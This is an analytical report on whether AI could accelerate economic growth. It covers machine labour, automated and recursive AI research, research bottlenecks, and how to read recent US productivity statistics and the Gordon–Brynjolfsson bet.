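About 14 years passed between the release of IBM's personal computer and the productivity pickup of 1995. If AI roughly followed the same course from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the pickup would begin around 2036. If every stage took a third as long, as adoption at work did, it would begin around 2027. A clear gain from AI before 2030 would be strong evidence that reorganization has sped up along with adoption. Whether the recent rise in US productivity is already such a gain is a separate question about the statistics.

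Depth of use should show up earlier. In the rapid scenario, the surveyed economists expect AI to be used in 24 percent of work hours by 2030. To reach that level, use would have to double a little faster than every two years from August 2026, after a year of almost no growth. That use could still be shallow, so the effects inside firms matter too. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. A gain several times larger by early 2029 would be hard to reconcile with slow diffusion.

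Double-digit growth would take much more. If income shares stayed constant, growth of 10 percent a year would require TFP across the whole economy to rise by about 6.2 percent a year. Manufacturing TFP rose almost that fast from 1919 to 1929, by 5.8 percent a year, or 76 percent in total. Hospitals, schools, shops and building sites would all have to improve about as fast as factories did in the 1920s. To do so by the mid-2030s, they would have to start far sooner after AI's arrival than factories did after electricity's.

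## How AI labor and automated research could speed up growth

Slow diffusion and weak links limit what people can do with AI as a tool. The strongest case for growth acceleration treats AI as a worker instead, and it rests on two mechanisms. If machines can do all the work that people do, an economy can enlarge its workforce by building more machines. If machines can also do research, a larger machine workforce produces more ideas, some of which improve the machines. The first mechanism could work without new ideas, and the second could begin while people still do most ordinary work.

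### Labor that investment can buy

When firms add machines but not workers, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are fewer workers per machine. Saving more to buy machines therefore makes a country richer but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. Full automation would remove this limit because machines would also supply the labor, so doubling the number of machines would double output.

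Growth in such an economy depends on three numbers. Let *s* be the share of output that the economy saves and invests, *v* the capital-output ratio (the value of the capital that produces one dollar of output a year), and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. Then

growth = *s*/*v* − *d*

With saving of 25 percent of output, depreciation of 5 percent and a capital-to-output ratio of 3, roughly what rich economies have today, growth is 3.3 percent a year. With a ratio of 1, it is 20 percent. If the machines that replaced workers cost as much relative to their output as today's buildings and equipment, the economy would have to save 45 percent of its output to grow by 10 percent a year. Full automation would therefore produce double-digit growth at normal saving rates only if the machines were also cheap or very productive.

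In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the hardware for one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the saving rate. The model combines AI workers with ordinary capital, gives labor a weight of 0.7, and assumes no technological progress. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the threshold is about $15,000. They estimated that hardware capable of 10^15 operations a second, a common guess for the speed of the human brain, cost about the same when they wrote.

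They ignored depreciation. The table assumes 5 percent depreciation and 25 percent saving, keeps their other assumptions, and shows what a machine worker could cost at each growth rate.

| Capital-output ratio | Growth per year | Cost of a machine worker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3% | about $130,000 |
| 1.67 | 10% | about $55,000 |
| 1 | 20% | about $27,000 |
| 0.71 | 30% | about $17,000 |

The $15,000 estimate is fragile. It covers computing hardware but not a robot body, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, says that a machine worker's computing needs are highly uncertain and that a surge in demand could raise chip prices. If a machine worker needed ten times as much hardware, growth would be about 2.5 percent. Faster depreciation would also reduce growth. If most capital were chips that lost a fifth of their value each year, a ratio of 1 would bring growth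 of 5 percent instead of 20. But chips lose value partly because better ones replace them, and better chips also lower the ratio.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) questions whether output would keep up with the number of workers, citing Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants means that each one adds little. This is a good objection if some other input stays fixed. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, equipment grows along with the workforce, so the inputs that might stay fixed are land, energy and raw materials. Epoch AI estimates that energy use could grow 1,000-fold and urban land about 100-fold. At 30 percent growth a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes 26 years. The physical limits are therefore high enough for a long boom, but these estimates do not show how quickly anyone could build the power plants.

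### Ideas that get harder to find

The second mechanism starts from the ideas production function, which Charles Jones proposed in its usual form in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls β the "fishing-out effect". When β is positive, each advance makes the next one harder, and a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth.

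The best evidence that β is positive, meaning that ideas get harder to find, comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In a passage quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, they find that US research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort over the same period to keep growth constant. No human population can sustain that increase of about 5.5 percent a year forever, but AI systems doing research might.

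The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. On its own, this is too weak to make growth explode. But under full automation the economy can also double its machines. If doubling the machines doubles output, then doubling machines and research together multiplies output by 2.5. The larger economy can then pay for more than twice as many machines and researchers, so the growth rate keeps rising. More generally, growth accelerates if λ/β plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1, so with returns of 0.32, the exponent on capital only has to exceed 0.68.

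The Foundation for American Innovation author expects the 0.32 figure to drift toward zero without a major breakthrough, but doesn't estimate how fast. The more basic problem is that the figure describes human researchers in an economy where people still did most of the work.

Erdil and Besiroglu weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections and gave about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century. The objections they take most seriously are regulation, the possibility that automation takes a century or more, and the difficulty of making AI do what its users intend. They think this difficulty could prevent explosive growth if it kept people in charge of a quarter of all tasks and those tasks were strong complements to the rest. Their estimate covers the years to 2100, while the economists' survey stopped at 2049, so the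 two forecasts conflict less than they appear to.

### AI that improves AI

The feedback loop could be much tighter inside AI research. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). That growth rate rises over time if returns to research are above 1 (that is, if λ is greater than β) and falls if they are below 1.

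Small differences in returns around 1 greatly change how long progress takes. Suppose researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1) and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With returns of 1.25, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and a 1,000-fold improvement takes just under three years. With returns of exactly 1, every doubling takes six months, and the same improvement takes five years. With returns of 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before, and the improvement takes more than twelve years.

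Researchers usually estimate the returns by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown, as Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* made this comparison and found that algorithms had probably improved faster, which implies returns above 1.

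Mathematically, returns above 1 lead to infinite efficiency at a finite date, but Ord shows that this requires the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink toward zero. If each generation of AI needs some minimum time for training and testing, progress can still be faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, so his result corrects the models' last stage more than their main prediction.

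Two calibrations from autumn 2026 test whether the loop already sustains itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so they take the returns to research to be 1. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points in turn multiply research effort by 2.7, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

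One estimate is that each point of model improvement actually raises engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. In a spring 2026 survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. At that rate, the feedback loop would help AI progress but not sustain an acceleration.

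Both the 9 percent estimate and the 15 percent threshold are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues believe the fourfold gain is an overestimate, and research needs computing power as well as engineers, so the true figure is probably below 9 percent. But they also cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the loop already exceeds. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year in which the benefit was probably rising.

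*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that the simple loop combines. Efficiency is research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own return, and both have to exceed 1.

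| | Estimated return | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

In simulations that draw each input from its range of uncertainty, AI progress accelerates indefinitely in 49 percent of cases. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of them. Progress accelerates indefinitely in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

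The 49 percent is more a measure of uncertainty than a forecast, since published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and for training new models, which is a serious omission. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, mostly experiments. They also cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large models most. If better algorithms need ever more computing power to be useful, improving software on a fixed stock of chips will eventually stop helping.

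Forecasters asked in 2025 gave lower odds of an acceleration. Experts gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Such a system would not guarantee an acceleration, because even fully automated research slows down if its returns are below 1.

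### From better AI to a faster economy

Davidson and colleagues connect the two mechanisms in a model where an advance in one field of research also raises productivity in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is alone. The same economists restate this condition in a World Commerce Review column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*: each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

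In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Although the 5 percent figure is low, full automation of software research is a strong assumption. Without it, the strength of the economic feedback loop matters much more. By comparison, the Anthropic institute's scenarios for 2030 include only a small effect of AI on research.

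In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the strengths of the loops add up, and growth in capability accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. Their 9 percent estimate implies a strength of about 0.6 for the loop inside AI research, so economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. To supply that, each additional point on the capabilities index would have to raise GDP by about 4 to 6 percent, by rough arithmetic from their figures. Anthropic's researchers estimate that AI raised US total factor productivity by less than 0.4 percent in total between the start of 2024 and mid-2026, while Claude models gained about 16 points in only part of that period. By this measure, the loop through the whole economy still has almost no strength.

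The feedback loop through AI companies' own budgets is much stronger. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, and investors have paid for computing power well ahead of that revenue. This spending can speed up AI for some time while GDP barely changes. It cannot continue indefinitely without growth in the wider economy, because the companies would run out of money from customers and investors.

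### Research has bottlenecks too

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a set of tasks that complement one another, so the weak links that slow the production of goods can also slow the production of ideas. He shows that when machines become 1 percent better, research speeds up by 1 percent times the machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 20 percent of a laboratory's spending, making them 10 percent better speeds up its work by about 2 percent. That share shrinks as the machines get better at the same tasks, as it does in the production of goods.

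The ceiling on gains from partial automation also applies to research. In a field where machines do half of the tasks at the same cost as people, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, machines 100 times as productive would make research on the same budget 3.3 times as fast. Even infinitely productive machines would make it only four times as fast. Research could become ten times as fast only if machines did at least 68 percent of the tasks.

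If research in every field sped up fourfold and stayed at that pace, returns of 0.32 imply that productivity would end up about 56 percent higher than otherwise. Spread over 30 years, that would add roughly 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Bottlenecks of this strength therefore allow a clear acceleration in growth, but they rule out sustained double-digit growth until machines take over more of the research.

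The tasks that remain are often physical. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) described an AI system, GNoME, that proposed ten times as many stable materials as scientists had known. He considers such tools truly creative, but someone still has to make the materials, test them and find a use for them. Oettl (2026) argues in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that software researchers can test almost everything on a computer, so AI can repeat the whole research cycle thousands of times, while new drugs and chips have to go through physical processes.

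Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's 2021 report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* and called 30 percent growth "very unlikely". He wrote that if an AI needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider to test its theories, the answer would take quite a while. He also pointed out that self-driving cars would replace drivers without getting passengers anywhere much faster. Large gains in transport need new kinds of vehicles, so a bottleneck in research also limits production.

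Davidson, replying to Jones, argued that enormous growth is possible with inventions that already exist. Some people consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. If AI let everyone consume that much, output per person would rise 100-fold, which takes about 18 years at 30 percent a year. The argument is good for things the rich buy that machines can supply more of, such as expert advice and well-made goods, but weaker for homes in the best locations. It also relies on the first mechanism, so it needs cheap robots as well as capable software.

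### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and, in November, the Riemann hypothesis. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of machine work, about as many hours as 440 people work in a year. For at least one kind of research, companies can now buy labor in bulk. US economic growth, meanwhile, stayed near its trend.

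If machines can outdo the best human mathematicians and leave GDP almost unchanged, an economist who accepts Benjamin Jones's argument about bottlenecks can take that as confirmation. Mathematics needs no laboratory, clinical trial or factory, so bottlenecks should matter least there. On this view, a shortage of intelligence was not the main constraint on the economy.

An optimist can reply that nobody should have expected a proof to raise GDP within months, since theorems aren't sold as products. On this view, the results show that AI can do original research, and mathematics came first because a computer can check the answers. Fields with slower feedback would follow as AI learned to handle them.

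Both readings fit a model that Cunningham and colleagues published in September. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Narrow progress can accelerate by itself if AI is good enough at tasks with checkable answers. Economic growth also accelerates only if better algorithms keep improving broad capabilities, which might not happen if, for example, good training data for messier work is scarce. They expected that AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress elsewhere remained slow.

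Both sides' models allow for famous proofs alongside ordinary growth, so seeing the two together should not change anyone's view of growth much, though it should change views on narrower questions. Oettl's slides from April 2026 present AI as a tool that augments human judgment and cannot replace it. That position is harder to maintain after the autumn, at least in mathematics. The results are also evidence against the view that an AI brilliant in one field would be competent in all the others. If AI keeps producing major theorems into the early 2030s while drugs, materials and machines reach the market no faster than before, the optimists' reply will look weaker and the bottleneck explanation much stronger.

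### Signs that the loop is closing

The most useful single number would be the growth of research output per unit of computing power, measured as the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability. For the loop to sustain itself, this efficiency has to grow faster than the research inputs behind it. Faster AI progress alone is poor evidence, because it may come from growth in the world's stock of AI chips, which increases about 3.3-fold a year. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about an acceleration, more than all the other inputs combined.

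The share of research that AI does without people would show how close AI is to taking over the remaining human tasks. The published figures mostly measure activity. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, and the share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, but neither figure measures how many more discoveries resulted. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces and how research spending is split among people, experiments and AI labor. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little progress, so would adding AI researchers.

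AI's share of research spending would also test Benjamin Jones's argument. If that share falls as AI improves, AI is getting cheaper at the same tasks while people do the rest. If it rises toward the whole budget, AI is taking over the bottlenecks.

None of this would show an effect on the economy until research outside AI sped up too. The long-run sign would be an end to the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. If research productivity stopped falling and research effort kept doubling every 13 years, productivity growth would also double every 13 years, from 1 percent a year to 2 and then 4. Sustained double-digit growth by 2040 would need either a steep rise in research productivity or machine workers cheap enough to make growth less dependent on new ideas. Economists could track the second possibility through the full cost of a machine that can do any job,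 including its body and chips. At today's saving rates, and on Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions, that cost would have to fall to about $55,000 for the economy to grow by 10 percent a year without new ideas.

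## What productivity statistics can show

US productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, and economists disagree about how much of the speedup is due to AI. The official figures are the most direct evidence on whether AI is raising growth, but they are noisy and the government keeps revising them. A very large effect would be obvious within a year or two, but an effect of the size most economists expect could take a decade or more to detect.

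### The latest figures

Output per hour in US nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. That was the fastest quarterly growth since 2020, and hours worked did not increase. Over the whole year, output per hour rose only 2.4 percent.

Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019. That is faster than the 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, but about the same as the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

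TFP is a better guide to technology because it excludes the effect of giving each worker more equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it once a year. The table uses the private nonfarm business figures from the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), released in March. The last column is the difference between the other two and reflects more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce.

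| Annual growth | Labor productivity | TFP | Capital and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% | 1.3 points |
| 2000–07 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.4 points |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.9 points |
| 2019–25 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.2 points |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.4 points |

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the 0.7-point pickup since 2019. But TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, while AI use was spreading.

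These figures will change. The estimate for the third quarter of 2026 rose from an initial 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent within five weeks. After the annual update of the national accounts in September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimates of productivity growth from 2.1 to 2.3 percent for 2025 and from 3.0 to 3.2 percent for 2024, and lowered its estimate for 2023 from 2.1 to 2.0 percent. The TFP figures in the table predate that update.

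The separate series for nonfinancial corporations had larger revisions. Before them, it showed productivity growth of 0.5, 2.8 and 2.9 percent in 2023, 2024 and 2025, which looked like a continuing acceleration. It now shows 1.1, 2.4 and 2.1 percent, with the peak in 2024. It also shows a rise of 5.0 percent over the latest four quarters. But these companies produce about two thirds of nonfarm business output, so if their productivity rose by 5.0 percent while the whole sector's rose by 2.4 percent, productivity in the remaining third must have fallen by nearly 3 percent. It is more likely that at least one of the two figures is wrong.

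### The dispute over the cause

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped develop the productivity J-curve, argued in February 2026 that AI's gains had begun to appear. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025. The official annual average is now 2.3 percent, although his estimate was close to the 2.8 percent that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported for the year to the fourth quarter. Economists mostly agree that productivity growth is strong, but they disagree about its cause.

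Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists, conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI, though they expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson similarly dates the faster growth from mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. He thinks AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration alone but may be contributing to it now.

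The starting date affects how fast recent productivity growth looks. The Kansas City Fed measures the climb from the third quarter of 2022 and says it coincides with the arrival of widely used generative AI. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after that quarter ended. Productivity was also recovering from a bad year in 2022, which makes growth from that point look faster. Syverson's growth rate since mid-2022, about 2.2 percent a year, is almost the same as the official rate since late 2019. If AI had caused the pickup, growth should have been clearly faster in the second half of the period since late 2019 than in the first.

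Estimates based on how much people use AI also imply a small effect. The Economist multiplied the increase in work hours spent using generative AI by the efficiency gains that studies have found. The result was a productivity boost of 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points over a year, which the newspaper called "almost certainly too generous" because workers may not use all the time they save productively. Anthropic's researchers estimate only 0.10 to 0.15 points a year. By their estimate, AI accounts for less than a fifth of the rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.3 percent. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, also attributes only a small part of the rise to AI.

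AI's effect on growth may have shrunk over the past year. AI adds to growth only while people use it more or get better results from it, and American workers spent a slightly smaller share of their hours using generative AI in August 2026 than in mid-2025. So AI contributed little to the latest year's 2.4 percent growth unless an hour of use now saves much more time than it did then. An hour of use could save that much more, since AI agents can work for hours after a person gives them a task, but nobody has shown this for the economy as a whole.

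Companies mostly describe the gains as still to come. According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), about 95 percent of earnings-call sentences that mention both AI and productivity refer to the future. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), US executives already report positive effects, but the gains measured at their firms are smaller than the gains they perceive.

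### Comparing industries by AI use

National productivity figures combine the effects of AI with those of everything else that happened after 2019. Comparing industries removes some of these other influences. If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have sped up most in the industries that use AI most.

Syverson calculates each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. He then measures how much that contribution changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compares the change with the employment-weighted share of the sector's firms that used AI in 2025. The relationship is positive but weak, and could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because its productivity growth rose sharply even though it uses little AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong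 and much less likely to be due to chance. But Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit, and there are too few sectors to drop many and still have a reliable result.

His later period also starts three years before ChatGPT, so a sector that surged in 2021 counts as evidence for AI if it adopted AI afterward. In a San Francisco Fed report, *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) makes the same kind of comparison with a better-timed later period, comparing 2024–25 with 2006–19. AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Professional services' contribution rose more than any other industry's, but the contributions of the other three did not grow faster than before. Two years of industry data are very noisy, which weakens Li's comparison.

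Two other studies reach similarly mixed results.

| | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syverson | 2019–25 against 2007–19 | Positive link with AI use, possibly chance |
| Li | 2024–25 against 2006–19 | Larger contribution from only one of the four heaviest users |
| Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* | Since late 2022 against the pre-pandemic trend | Positive link, but AI use explains little of the national pickup |
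| Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* | Statistical model of the industry accounts | AI raises productivity in the main version, but an alternative version is less robust |

Çakır Melek and Miller also find that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains since late 2022. Their two results are consistent if AI raises productivity in the industries that use it, but those industries are too small, or use it too little, to change the national total. Goldman Sachs reached a similar view in March, finding no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

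The evidence most favorable to optimists comes from the information sector, which includes software publishing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity there has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the whole economy. This need not contradict Li, because the two use different measures. The information sector employs few people, so even a sharp rise in its productivity growth adds little to the national figure. In a sector with 2 percent of all hours, annual productivity growth would have to rise by 5 percentage points to add 0.1 points nationally.

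The information figures are also ambiguous, because some of the sector's gain may come from selling AI rather than using it. Companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues. Gains among sellers are real output, but they do not show that AI makes customers more productive. Comparing software firms that sell AI with those that only use it would separate the two effects.

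Education is among the heaviest users of AI, but the output figures for most schools reflect their costs, so these tests could miss even a large improvement in teaching.

### Rival explanations and how to check them

Productivity often rises when firms work their employees and machines harder. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals per hour without any new technology. Economists call this a rise in utilization. They estimate it partly from the length of the working week, because firms that ask for longer hours probably also demand more effort.

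The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* gives quarterly figures for total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for changes in how intensively firms use labor and capital. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, unadjusted TFP rose by 1.1 percent, but adjusted TFP fell by 0.4 percent. Li uses the same data to show that output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. Investment and higher utilization accounted for 1.3 percentage points of that growth. Adjusted TFP grew by only 0.7 percent a year, compared with 0.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 2 percent during the boom of 1996 to 2004.

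This is the strongest statistical evidence against the view that AI already explains the pickup, but it isn't conclusive. Someone who believes in the J-curve would expect hidden investment to depress TFP at this stage. The August figures also predate the September update, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised second-quarter business productivity growth from 1.2 to 2.0 percent. The fall in adjusted TFP could shrink or disappear once the new data are included.

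The business cycle can be similarly misleading. Over the past year, nonfarm output grew by 2.6 percent while hours worked grew by only 0.2 percent. This could be because firms need fewer people thanks to AI, or because firms that are nervous about hiring are temporarily getting more out of their existing staff. If staff are overworked, growth in output per hour should slow when hiring recovers, whereas a gain from AI should remain.

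Changes in who is working matter less now. In 2020, firms laid off many younger and less educated workers, which raised average output per hour without any worker becoming more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the skill and experience of the workforce improved by 2.8 percent that year and then declined by 0.8 percent in 2021. In 2024 and 2025 they improved by 0.6 percent a year, close to the long-run average of 0.5 percent, so changes in the workforce can't explain the pickup. TFP already excludes this effect. But if AI leads firms to hire fewer beginners, as some early evidence suggests, TFP will also exclude a change that AI caused.

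Syverson points to a burst of new businesses and job switching as the economy reopened after the pandemic, around the time the acceleration began. New firms tend to be either unusually productive or short-lived, and workers who switch jobs often move to better-run companies. If this burst is the main cause, most of the gain in each industry should come from workers moving between firms. If AI is the main cause, existing firms should have become more productive after they adopted it. Statisticians with access to individual firms' records could measure how much of the gain came from each source.

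The data center boom is harder to separate out because it is part of the AI economy. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, examine how the national accounts record it. A new data center counts as output when a company builds it, whether or not anyone makes good use of it. Imported chips do not add to GDP, but American design, construction and equipment do. Once the data center is running, it also raises capital per hour worked. AI investment could therefore raise labor productivity for several years, even if AI does not make its users more productive.

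So far the investment boom has had a narrow effect on what the country can produce. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that manufacturing capacity has grown almost only in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, which make up about 3 percent of manufacturing output. In the rest of manufacturing, capacity is still below its pre-pandemic level.

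TFP is again the better measure. It still includes any gains at the firms that make the equipment, but the San Francisco Fed also estimates TFP separately for equipment and for the rest of business output. Gains from using AI should appear mostly in the second estimate. In a July note, economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) set out indicators to track whether AI's effects spread beyond investment into the labor market and overall productivity.

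### How long an acceleration takes to show

Even a perfect method of attribution needs a visible acceleration to explain, and annual productivity growth varies so much that a moderate one takes years to stand out. Suppose annual growth typically varies by *s* percentage points around its average. Over *n* years, the average growth rate has a standard error, or typical random error, of *s*/√*n*. By a common rule of thumb, a change stands out when it is at least two standard errors. A rise of *d* points therefore takes about

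*n* = (2*s*/*d*)² years

With *s* at 1.5 points, a 1-point rise in growth takes (3/1)², or nine, years to detect. An 8-point rise, from 2 to 10 percent, would be detectable in the first year.

The recent record is noisier than that. The St. Louis Fed's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* gives TFP growth of 3.9 percent in 2021, −1.1 percent in 2022, and 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8 percent in the next three years. The standard deviation of these five figures is 1.8 percentage points, mainly because of the pandemic. The table compares the two assumptions, with results rounded up to whole years.

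| Rise in annual growth | Years needed if *s* = 1.5 | Years needed if *s* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 900 | 1,296 |
| 0.7 points | 19 | 27 |
| 1 point | 9 | 13 |
| 2 points | 3 | 4 |
| 3 points | 1 | 2 |
| 8 points | 1 | 1 |

Acemoglu's estimate for AI is below 0.1 points a year, which is too small for national statistics ever to confirm. The 0.7-point row matches the acceleration Syverson describes, from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. If that acceleration lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than otherwise, a substantial gain that still could not be distinguished from chance.

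The formula understates how long economists would have to wait to detect moderate gains. If growth has truly risen by 1 point, the measured rise after nine years has only an even chance of exceeding two standard errors, because random variation is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Raising that chance to about 84 percent takes 20 years. The formula also assumes that economists know the old growth rate exactly. If they have to estimate it from the 12 years between 2007 and 2019, the error in that estimate adds to the error in the new one, and the wait grows from nine years to 36. A longer baseline would shorten the wait, but economists would have to assume that the underlying growth rate did not change during it.

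People who forecast double-digit growth can blame noise for disappointing figures for a year or two at most after the date they predicted. A rise of 8 points would be more than four standard errors after a single year, even if *s* is 1.8 and economists have to estimate the old growth rate from 12 years of data. People who expect AI to add a point to growth can reasonably blame noise until well into the 2030s, and people who expect almost nothing can dismiss good figures for just as long.

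A gain of 2 or 3 points in a single year can be a false alarm. TFP growth in 2021 was 3.3 points above its 2007–19 average, which is 2.2 standard errors if *s* is 1.5. That was enough to indicate a boom by the rule of thumb, but TFP fell the next year. For gains of this size, economists therefore need several years of data or some other way to rule out a rebound.

Some methods try to detect a change sooner. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* uses a regime-switching model, which assumes that the economy is always in either a fast or a slow phase and estimates the probability of each. It compares recent data with the 1990s, when labor productivity also picked up before TFP did, and offers "cautious optimism". The official averages are consistent with that precedent, since TFP grew faster from 2000 to 2007 than in the 1990s. But such a model can detect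 a change sooner because it assumes in advance what a boom looks like, which is a strong assumption with only one earlier technology boom to learn from.

### The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet

Brynjolfsson has bet that output per hour in private nonfarm business will grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. He made the bet with Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist who has long argued that recent inventions matter less for growth than electricity and the combustion engine did. They registered it on the website Long Bets for $400, and Brynjolfsson told Marketplace in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that it was "more of a reputational bet".

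Productivity grew 2.3 percent a year through the third quarter of 2026, which puts Brynjolfsson comfortably ahead in his bet with Gordon. Gordon can win only if growth from then on is below about 0.8 percent a year, roughly half the rate of the 2010s, or if revisions are unusually large.

If Brynjolfsson won his bet on productivity growth, that would be good evidence against the view that the slow growth of the 2010s was permanent. It would be little evidence of AI's effect, because the bet's terms do not require AI to be the cause. It would be even less evidence of double-digit growth, since the bet's threshold is below the average rate of productivity growth since 1947.

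### What strong evidence would look like

The evidence for an AI effect would be much stronger if adjusted TFP growth returned to 2 percent a year, its rate during the 1996–2004 boom. That rate is 1.5 points above the 2005–2022 rate, and with *s* at 1.5 the difference would be detectable after about four years. A similar rise in labor productivity alone would be less convincing, because a large enough investment boom could produce it.

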